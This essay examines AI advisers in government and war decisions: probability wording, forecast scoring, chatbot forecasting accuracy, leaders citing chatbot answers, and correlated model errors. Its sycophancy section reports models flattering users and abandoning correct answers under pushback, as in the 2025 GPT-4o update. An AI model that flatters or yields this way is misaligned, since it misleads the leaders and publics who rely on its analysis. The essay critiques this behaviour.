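A government can reduce these risks by settling the rules before a crisis. Every option paper that recommends force would need a counter-case, so that nobody has to look disloyal by asking for one. The official who manages the papers, rather than the plan's author, would commission it. If that official also runs a department, a small review office like Israel's should commission it instead and send the result straight to the leader.

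The AI would get all the evidence the plan's drafters had, including dissents and the original reports behind the summaries. It would first list the assumptions the plan depends on, then write the strongest case against the plan and describe the best alternative.

An official who really doubts the plan would then check every claim, delete anything the AI made up, add what the files don't contain and sign the result. This makes the paper the argument of someone who believes it and can defend it in the meeting, so nobody should call that person a devil's advocate. If no official is willing to sign, the paper can still go forward, clearly labelled as an AI exercise.

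The leader and the principals would read the counter-case after writing down their own first judgements, but before anyone recommended a course of action in the meeting. The plan's author would have to respond in writing by changing the plan, giving evidence against the objection, or accepting it as a risk. The leader would then question the author and the dissenter together. In the blockade example, the admiral would have to answer the objection about mines by saying how many minesweepers were available and when they could arrive, rather than just saying that the navy was confident.

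If the facts change, as they did when Kennedy's advisers learned about the lost U-2, staff should update the counter-case before the leader gives the order. They should also record what each counter-case changed. If a dozen in a row have changed nothing, it is more likely that nobody is reading the objections than that every plan was excellent.

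## Telling leaders how likely things are

If a plan's author calls retaliation "possible" and the official who signed the case against the plan calls it "likely", the leader can't tell whether they disagree about what the enemy will do or are using different words for the same odds. American intelligence officers ran into this problem at the start of the Cold War, and a language model that writes "likely" without a number causes the same problem.

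### Words for odds

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds he had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and found that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

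Kent proposed tying a few phrases to numbers. "Probable" would mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "almost certain" about 93, give or take 6. In his example, readers of an estimate that called it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down a U-2 should understand that there was about a 25 per cent chance he would. Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets", and one of them complained that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended odds however carefully he wrote. In a survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, respondents generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed widely about other terms.

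Kennedy received one of these vague phrases before the Bay of Pigs. On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Robert McNamara that the CIA's plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Their memo gave no percentage. General David Gray, who had worked on the evaluation and briefed the Chiefs, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that he had meant about 30 per cent.

The rest of the memo was clearer than the phrase "fair chance". It warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that supplies would be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. The memo assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, from which the exiles could retreat into the mountains, but Kennedy approved one at the Bay of Pigs, where that retreat was hardly possible. Even a clear figure of 30 per cent would therefore have needed revising. A person or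 a model summarising the memo in one line could easily have kept "fair chance" and dropped the conditions.

American and British analysts now use official scales for stating likelihood. The American one comes from a 2015 directive on analytic standards, and the British one is called the probability yardstick.

| American term | Chance (%) | British term | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 | Remote chance | 0–5 |
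| Very unlikely | 5–20 | Highly unlikely | 10–20 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | Unlikely | 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | Realistic possibility | 40–50 |
| Likely | 55–80 | Likely or probable | 55–75 |
| Very likely | 80–95 | Highly likely | 80–90 |
| Almost certain | 95–99 | Almost certain | 95–100 |

An American analyst can call a 44 per cent chance "unlikely", while a British colleague would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. The British scale also has no term for some probabilities, such as 52 per cent.

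Better lists of probability terms would help a little. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) compared the lists that American and British intelligence then used with lists based on evidence about how readers interpret the terms, and found that people understood the evidence-based lists better. But any list of seven terms discards detail. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to a few verbal categories made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Printing the number beside the word avoids most of these problems.

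A chatbot follows neither scale unless someone tells it to. If a staff member copies the word "likely" from a chatbot's answer into an option paper, readers will probably assume the official range applies.

### The estimates on bin Laden

Numbers can confuse a president too. In spring 2011 Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to accounts collected in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), the head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the probability as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. Most people said about 80, and a few went as low as 40 or 30. Obama reportedly complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

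Morell said the advisers were all looking at the same evidence, and that past experience explained the gaps between their estimates. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become cautious.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader choosing between actions can always reduce such a range to one number. If one urn holds 40 red marbles out of 100 and another holds 80, someone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of red. A president who finds estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally believable should likewise act as if the chance were 60 per cent. The simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69, well above Obama's figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser also think the lowest estimate deserved less weight, because it came from a team told to be sceptical. In a 2014 radio interview carried by WUSF, Friedman said that analysts should have given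 Obama a single weighted average and a separate statement of their confidence in it.

Averaging works badly when advisers know different things. In another of the article's examples, two analysts initially put the chance of a country attacking its neighbour at 5 per cent. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the figure to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40. Their average is 35, but anyone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two signs are independent, the combined chance is about 84 per cent. An AI adviser that has both reports should therefore base its estimate on the evidence in them instead of averaging their conclusions.

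Likelihood is also different from confidence. An analyst might give a 50 per cent chance both to a coin landing heads and to an unfamiliar general attacking, but would expect to learn more only about the general. Official American practice is to rate confidence as low, moderate or high according to the quality of the evidence, and to state it in a separate sentence from the likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that people still struggle to define "confidence". Their suggestion in the bin Laden article, that analysts should say how far new information could move the estimate, is more useful to a leader because it shows whether waiting is worthwhile.

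### Keeping score

A single forecast is hard to judge. If an adviser gives a raid a 70 per cent chance of success and it fails, the adviser may have been wrong or unlucky. With many forecasts, anyone can check whether the adviser is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

The Brier score measures accuracy more generally. For each forecast, the scorer finds the difference between the probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The scorer then squares each difference and averages the squares. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The table shows the scores of two invented advisers.

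| Event | Happened? | Bold adviser | Squared error | Cautious adviser | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy mobilises | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Enemy closes a strait | No | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Enemy accepts talks | Yes | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Enemy fires on an escort | No | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.208 | | 0.175 |

Both advisers thought the wrong outcome was more likely in the last event. The bold adviser was closer on the other three but still scored worse, because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes much more weight.

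By this measure, officials' quick judgements are poor. Friedman studied 1,894 officials who estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90 per cent, the statements were true about 58 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. On average they gave true statements higher chances than false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what they knew. They were especially prone to believing false statements. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't.

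These were survey answers, and agencies can do better with time and review. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. But his survey results make Obama's 50/50 look more sensible than it did in 2014. Statements that officials rated at 80 per cent were true only 55 per cent of the time. If Obama's advisers were similarly overconfident, he was right to lower their estimates.

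### From a probability to an order

A leader also has to decide how high a probability must be before acting on it. Suppose a report says that an enemy crew is fuelling a missile, and the leader can strike it or wait. Let L be the loss from striking on a false alarm, and M the loss from failing to strike when the alarm is true. Each measures how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, striking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and waiting has an expected loss of p × M. Striking has the lower expected loss when

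p > L / (L + M)

If the leader sets L at 60 and M at 40, the threshold is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60 per cent.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Expected loss from striking | Expected loss from waiting | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 25.2 | 23.2 | Waiting |
| 60% | 24.0 | 24.0 | Neither |
| 62% | 22.8 | 24.8 | Striking |

A four-point change reverses the choice, and rerunning a model or rewording its question could easily move its estimate that much. All three estimates count as "likely" on both official scales, so a leader who received only that word couldn't apply the threshold.

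Close to the threshold, the two expected losses are nearly the same, so a small error in p adds little expected loss, but a large error can add much more. Suppose a leader sets L at 80, because a strike could start a wider war, and M at 20. The threshold is then 80 per cent. An adviser puts p at 90 per cent, so the leader strikes. If such claims come true only 58 per cent of the time, as in Friedman's survey, the strike has an expected loss of 33.6, nearly three times the 11.6 from waiting.

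The losses are often harder to agree on than the probability. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a needless war is than a missile hitting an ally's port, and a minister may reasonably reject the leader's numbers. But a model that only recommends a strike has in effect weighed those losses for the leader without showing how. If officials ask the model only for the probability, the people responsible for the decision can argue about L and M themselves.

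The formula also leaves out the option to wait a few hours. If a drone could photograph the launcher by noon and the picture might move the estimate from 62 per cent to 20 or 90, the leader should probably wait, unless the missile could be gone by then.

Obama's decision shows that a confusing estimate doesn't always change the result. He ordered the raid believing the odds were about even, so his threshold for acting must have been lower than that. An estimate of 69 per cent would have led to the same order.

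### Do numbers make leaders reckless?

Many intelligence officers have feared that numbers would make guesses look scientific. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear on 407 national security officials and about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

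In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three American hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65 per cent and 80 per cent. The 199 officials who saw only the hostage case rated the raid on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.3 among those given words and 4.5 among those given numbers. Those given numbers were also more willing to wait for more information.

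Numbers made no significant difference to overall support among another 208 officials, who read about three kinds of operation, though the online participants became more cautious. The results contradict the fear that numbers encourage recklessness, but they are only moderate evidence that numbers make officials more careful.

Part of the caution may arise because readers given numbers can multiply 0.65 by 0.80 and see that the raid has only a 52 per cent chance of bringing the hostages home. Readers given "likely" and "very likely" can't do that calculation, and some may also have taken "very likely" to mean more than 80 per cent.

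People who had to produce estimates did worse with numbers. In the second experiment, officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Part of the gap came from how the researchers converted the phrases into numbers for scoring. The gap shrank to 6 per cent when they used other people's typical readings of the phrases, and it was not significant among the better half of the forecasters. Friedman's larger study later found no meaningful difference between words and numbers.

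Friedman and colleagues conclude that the results favour numbers on balance, despite some drawbacks. An AI adviser produces the estimate and the leader reads it, so the first experiment is more relevant to the leader. However, the numbers in that experiment came from human analysts and were clearly labelled as subjective. A chatbot may give a figure such as "63 per cent" without that warning.

### How well models forecast

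Models have become good at forecasting public events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people about future events, so nobody can look up the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of late 2025 to early 2028. Newer models are much more capable on most tests, so the gap may already have closed.

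A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. The system combines several models and researches each question at length, so a leader who types one question into a chatbot shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

A model's stated confidence is less reliable than these rankings suggest. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on exam questions matched its accuracy closely before the company trained it on human ratings, and less closely afterwards. KalshiBench, a test published in December 2025, put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five newer models. All five were overconfident, and only one did better than always guessing the overall rate at which events in the set happened. These results don't necessarily contradict ForecastBench's, because Brier scores depend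 heavily on how hard the questions are.

A government could correct for this by recording a model's forecasts. If events it rates as 90 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time, staff can read 90 as 70. The correction would hold only for similar questions, and only until the vendor changed the model.

### Why wars supply few tests

Most forecasting questions concern elections, prices and other events with frequent, public results. Wars are rare, which makes a bad forecaster hard to detect. Suppose two in every 100 crises lead to war. A model that always gives war a 2 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives dangerous and harmless crises the same forecast. Its Brier score is 0.0196. A model that always gives war a zero chance misses both wars but scores 0.0200, which is almost as good.

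Even a hundred crises would be too few to reliably tell a 2 per cent risk of war from a 4 per cent risk. If the true rate were 2 per cent, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of four or more wars, and a forecaster who had said 4 per cent might look right. There have been far fewer than a hundred crises between nuclear-armed states.

Leaders also mostly ask conditional questions, such as whether the enemy will retaliate if they strike. If they don't strike, nobody learns the answer. A model's record of forecasting elections is therefore some evidence that it can weigh public information, but weak evidence that it can predict how a general will respond to an air raid.

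### What an AI estimate should carry

The record can't show whether a model's probability estimate in a war is reliable, so the leader needs to see what the estimate depends on. In the missile case, suppose a model estimates a 60 per cent chance of a launch.

Staff can start by asking the model for a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended the same way. If 3 of the last 20 reports of fuelling came before a launch, the base rate is 15 per cent. To raise the estimate from 15 to 60 per cent, the new evidence must be about 8.5 times as likely if a launch is coming as if the crew is only training. Staff can then ask the model which evidence is that strong. If it can cite only the fuelling, which was also reported in the other 17 cases, the estimate is too high.

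The estimate also needs a range showing where it could move before the deadline. If the range is 45 to 75 per cent and the leader's threshold for acting is 60, more information could reverse the decision, and the model should name that information. For example, "A photograph of the fuel trucks leaving would lower this to 20 per cent" gives an intelligence agency something to look for. If the leader must choose immediately, "45 to 75 per cent" is no different from 60, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's reasoning.

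Staff should put the question to the model perhaps 20 times and report the middle answer and the spread. If the answers run from 35 to 75 per cent, the leader knows not to let a decision depend on whether the estimate is above 60. A narrow spread is less informative, because every run may rest on the same false report. Agreement between different models can also give false confidence. The paper should print the spread and the range separately, because the spread measures how unstable the model is, while the range describes what officials might still learn about the enemy.

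Because the first number on a page can anchor the leader, the base rate should come before the model's estimate.

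## Using AI analysis to justify a decision already made

A leader can also ask for an AI estimate after deciding what to do. The answer may be accurate, but by then it can only change how the decision looks to colleagues, parliament and the public. Officials may seek analysis only where they expect it to support the plan, select the parts that do, or publish a version that omits the uncertainties.

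Governments have to explain their decisions, and they can legitimately use good evidence to do so. But presenting AI analysis as the reason for a decision they had already made is misleading, because people then assume that different analysis would have led to a different decision.

### Iraq, 2002–03

The best-documented case, which did not involve AI, is the run-up to the invasion of Iraq. On 23 July 2002, eight months before the invasion, Tony Blair met ministers and officials in Downing Street. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, had just been to Washington. According to the minutes, he reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, thought the case for war was thin, because Libya, North Korea and Iran were all more capable than Iraq in weapons of mass destruction.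 The Sunday Times published the minutes in 2005, and they became known as the Downing Street memo.

The memo records one official's impression of another government, as written down by someone else. Robin Niblett, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that "fixed around" can mean "bolted on" rather than "altered" in British English. Even on that reading, officials would have been using intelligence to justify a policy they had already settled on.

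Three British inquiries examined what happened next, including the dossier on Iraq's weapons that Blair's government published that September. None found that officials had invented intelligence. Lord Hutton thought in 2004 that Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have subconsciously influenced the intelligence chiefs who approved the wording. Lord Butler's review found that the dossier went as far as the intelligence allowed and left out warnings about how limited that intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry found in 2016 that Blair's office had not improperly influenced the text, but that the government had presented its judgements about the threat with unjustified certainty.

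The US Senate Intelligence Committee reached a similar conclusion. Its 2004 report found that most of the key judgements in the main American estimate of Iraq's weapons, from October 2002, were overstated or unsupported. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. But the public version of the estimate dropped phrases such as "we judge", which presented opinions as facts. A second report, in 2008, compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had. It found support for many of their statements about weapons, but not for the suggestion that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

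Paul Pillar, who oversaw intelligence analysis on the Middle East at the time, explained in Foreign Affairs in 2006 how this could happen without direct pressure. The Bush administration kept asking the agencies to look harder for links between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda. Each request was legitimate, but together they produced a large amount of material on one side of the question. Pillar also wrote that the administration went to war without requesting any strategic assessment of Iraq. Senators had requested the October estimate.

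### Asking until the answer suits

Pillar's analysts took days or weeks to answer each request, and they remembered being asked. A leader can ask a chatbot the same question ten times in a few minutes, and nobody else has to know about the first nine answers.

Suppose a model gives a favourable answer for 80 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones, and the cabinet thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad (the figures are made up). If the leader asks once and the answer is favourable, the chance that the plan is good rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the leader asks up to ten times and stops at the first favourable answer, a bad plan has an 89 per cent chance of getting one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a good plan is almost certain to. A favourable answer then raises the chance that the plan is good to only 53 per cent. A cabinet that sees only the favourable answer can't tell how many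 times the leader asked.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which is roughly true only if they differ by chance. This kind of search would not work on a model that gives the same answer every time, but the leader could still reword the question or reveal which answer they want.

### Sycophancy

Hints work because models tend to agree with their users. In their 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues challenged assistants' correct answers by writing that they didn't think the answer was right and asking if the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 per cent of the time. Training on human ratings was part of the cause, because raters sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

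That model is long obsolete, but the problem returned on a larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised nearly everything, including plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. The company explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. That August, OpenAI said GPT-5 had cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to draw out flattery.

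Outside researchers still found a lot of sycophancy in AI models in 2025. Myra Cheng and colleagues presented moral conflicts to 11 models, once from each side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models' answers supported whichever side was presented. If the same happened in a cabinet, a minister who wanted an ultimatum and one who opposed it could each bring a chatbot's endorsement to the meeting.

Cheng's team also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers as better. In experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Participants still saw these chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as biased.

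None of these experiments tested leaders or questions about war, and newer models may flatter less. The results about users will probably hold for longer, because they depend more on how much people like agreement than on any one model. A leader who believes a flattering answer is neutral will also present it to others more convincingly.

### What TIME reported about Grok and Venezuela

Cortellessa published the account of Trump's session with Grok on 1 October 2026. Its description of what happened in the room relies on one unnamed official who was present. Musk met Trump in the Oval Office in December 2025, and neither man disclosed the meeting. Trump spent hours asking Grok questions, mostly about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and predicted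 that many Venezuelans would celebrate his downfall.

US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later, on 3 January 2026. Celebrations followed, and officials told TIME that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious", according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). The same article notes that TIME carried no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) observes that TIME did not report that Grok recommended the capture.

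Nobody has published the chat, so Grok's reported answer is second-hand. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia later wrote to Trump about the session (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They put Grok's description of Maduro in quotation marks, but their footnote cites a TechCrunch article about the TIME report, so the words may be Grok's, the official's or a journalist's.

### Influence or justification

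To tell whether analysis influenced a decision or only justified it, outsiders can check whether the leader had committed to the plan before requesting the analysis, whether the question left room for an unwelcome answer, and whether anyone discarded earlier answers. They can also ask whether a contrary answer would have changed the decision, though this is the hardest to determine.

| Test | Iraq, 2002–03 | Grok and Venezuela, 2025–26 |
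|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dearlove thought Washington was set on war in July, and the main estimate came in October | Trump was already acting against Maduro, but reportedly ordered the raid after the session |
| Wording | Officials kept asking for links to al-Qaeda | Trump asked how people would react, not whether to act; his exact words are unknown |
| Discarded answers | The public version of the estimate lost its caveats | Unknown |
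| Contrary answer | UN inspectors found no stockpiles in nearly four months, and the invasion went ahead | Unknown |

The timing of the Grok session suggests, but does not prove, that Trump had already decided on the raid. On 15 October 2025, weeks before the session, he publicly confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026). He would not say whether they were meant to remove Maduro. El Español interprets a special forces exercise that Trump watched in June as practice for storming Maduro's bunker. But armed forces prepare many operations that presidents never order, and Trump could have been planning the raid while still undecided about it.

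Trump's reported question was reasonable for someone still deciding, but it was also easy to get a pleasing answer to. It assumed that the capture would succeed, and left out who would govern Venezuela afterwards and what losses the raid might cause. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and Trump could not have learned from a forecast of celebrations whether that would work.

Grok was also unlikely to give a contrary answer, because Maduro's unpopularity was well known and the opposition had published tally sheets from the 2024 election showing him losing by about two to one. If Trump's aides had already told him this, Grok's answer gave him reassurance but no new information. Reassurance can matter to a hesitating president, but nobody has reported that Trump was hesitating.

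Trump does not appear to have cited Grok publicly to defend the raid, so the case doesn't fit the pattern of Iraq either. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The session may have affected Trump's opinion of Grok more than it affected the raid. One correct answer to an easy question is a poor reason to trust a chatbot with a hard one, and Trump was at war with Iran less than two months later.

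### A memo against the Iran war

In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Tufts University professor Alex de Waal describes asking Claude, after the war had begun, to write the memo that a national security adviser might have given Trump beforehand. He told it to use only public material dated no later than 26 February 2026, two days before the attack. He described a plan to join Israel in an attack that would begin by assassinating Iran's supreme leader, and asked for possible outcomes and risks, including how Iran would retaliate.

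Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. It put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10 to 15 per cent, a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50, and a stalemate with hardliners in control at 35 to 45. It treated a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which it called "the Venezuela model", as speculative. The midpoints of the three ranges total 97.5 per cent, so the estimates are at least consistent.

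The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went. It also warned that American and Israeli war aims would diverge, and that the two governments should settle before the operation whose target list would govern. It ended with a request that the administration weigh alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

This example shows that a chatbot won't always support its user's plan. De Waal wrote the prompt on behalf of a president considering an attack, and the resulting memo still came close to a recommendation against attacking. He published his prompt, so anyone can repeat the exercise.

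The memo is weaker as evidence that Claude would have forecast the war correctly. De Waal checked that every source it cited was dated 26 February or earlier, but he wrote the prompt knowing that the war had happened. He chose which opening move to describe, asked specifically about retaliation, and reports only one answer. Someone who supported the war could ask for a memo on the benefits of attacking and publish that.

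Trump had reportedly heard the memo's main warning, about the strait, before he attacked, so a contrary answer from Claude might not have changed his decision.

### "I asked Gemini"

Unlike Trump, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has openly used an AI's answer to defend his position. On 21 October 2026 he published a post on X headed "I asked Gemini". His critics had said the heads of two new bodies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecutions, should not attend cabinet meetings because they might have to investigate or prosecute members of the government. Lee used the Google chatbot's answer to argue that the law put both bodies under the president's authority.

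Opposition politicians soon got responses from Gemini that supported them instead. According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), one obtained a warning that attendance could make the investigators look less independent, and another reported a response that called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Others asked Gemini whether Lee's suspended criminal trials should resume, and reportedly got the answer that of course they should.

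Lee replied that he had not needed Gemini to tell him the answer and had cited it to show that his critics contradicted basic facts. By his own account, then, he used AI to justify a settled position. His office said he had only checked facts about the law, but the post, which 聯合新聞網's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* reproduces in Korean, also calls the critics' position sophistry and a dangerous idea, which are opinions. The text doesn't include a question, so readers can't see what Lee asked.

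Before he took office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

Two days after his post, and almost certainly because of it, a South Korean journalist interviewed Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology. She names no politician in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), but the journalist asked her about "publicly displaying its answer to lend authority to a political argument". Bryson answered that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She warned that a chatbot's answer may not be based on the sources it lists, although people can still check whether those sources support the answer. When she used an AI-generated image in a talk, she put the prompt and the model's name on the slide.

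By that standard Lee did better than Trump, who told reporters in September that he used AI but, when they asked how, replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) contrasts the two. Because Lee was open about his use, his opponents could ask the same chatbot their own questions and get different answers, which weakened the chatbot's authority more than any rebuttal.

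Citing AI analysis to justify a war would make the public argument over it less fair. If a president announced that an AI system had read the secret intelligence and concluded that an attack was imminent, opponents could not repeat the analysis without the documents. Critics could not check the secret intelligence behind Blair's 2002 dossier on Iraq either, but an AI system would also appear to have no stake in the result.

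### The fight over the records

Raskin and Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October 2026 telling him to preserve everything he and his staff had typed into chatbots for official purposes, along with the answers. They also asked for a closed-door briefing on ten subjects by 11 November. One was Trump's own use of chatbots, including in front of outsiders such as Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats*. MeriTalk reports that they also want to know whether vendors can keep or read White House prompts. That matters for secrecy as well as history, because anyone who can read a logged question about capturing Maduro learns that the president is thinking about it.

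The two Democrats argue that chatbot prompts and answers "plainly fall within" the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes the records of a president's official work public property. The argument seems sound for a question about Venezuela, though a question about Trump's legacy could be personal. No court has ruled on it. The National Archives' advice on keeping AI prompts, as FedScoop describes it, is for agencies, which come under a different law.

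It is also unclear where the chat is stored. Nobody has reported whether Trump used a White House device or Musk's phone, so the only copy may belong to xAI or to Musk. A 2014 amendment requires a president who creates a record in a private messaging account to copy it to an official one within 20 days. But it defines messages as communications between individuals, which may exclude a conversation with a machine.

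A White House official answered that the administration "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". But in April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. If the White House accepts that opinion, it may believe that the law requires very little. *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy* (Bruggeman and Charalambous, 2026) reports senators' fears that the White House's new policy would let officials destroy important records. Historians have sued to defend the act, and in August members of Congress filed a brief supporting them, which the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force describes in *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief*.

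There seems to have been no public sign of a briefing since the November deadline. Raskin and Garcia, in the minority, could not compel one. That will change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and gain subpoena power, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Raskin will chair the Judiciary Committee. WFTV's *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* reports that he has already written to several agencies about official messages on such apps.

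If Congress obtained the full log, it could see when and how often Trump asked about Maduro, and in what words. It still could not tell whether he would have called off the raid if Grok had predicted riots. A leader could provide that evidence by writing down, before asking the AI, which answer would change the decision. If no answer would, the leader has already decided and should not tell the cabinet that the AI's analysis was the reason for the decision.

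## When advisers and rival governments consult similar models

A leader will usually trust a forecast more when the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service all give it than when only one does. The extra trust is justified only if they could have gone wrong separately. If the three consulted related language models, they may all have made the same mistake. The tendency of two advisers to be wrong on the same questions, often in the same way, is called correlated error.

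### What ten opinions are worth

Suppose ten ministries each estimate the chance that a blockading fleet will withdraw, and each typically misses by 20 percentage points (the figures are made up). If their errors are unrelated, some ministries will guess too high and others too low, so averaging the estimates cancels much of the error. If they all err in the same direction, the average will also miss by about 20 points.

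Let s² be the variance of one ministry's error, and r the correlation between any two ministries' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n estimates then has a variance of

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding ministries shrinks only the second term. The first, r × s², remains however many the leader asks. Dividing s² by the whole expression gives the number of independent advisers that would be equally useful:

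n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If ten ministries each make an estimate with a typical error of 20 points, and their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging the estimates reduces the typical error to 6.3 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, averaging reduces the typical error only to 16 points, and the ten estimates are equivalent to about 1.6 independent estimates (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4).

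| Correlation between errors | 3 advisers count as | 10 advisers count as | 100 advisers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula assumes that the advisers are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also ignores any constant bias. If every model overrates air power by 10 points on every question, the average will too, even at r = 0.

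### Do models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

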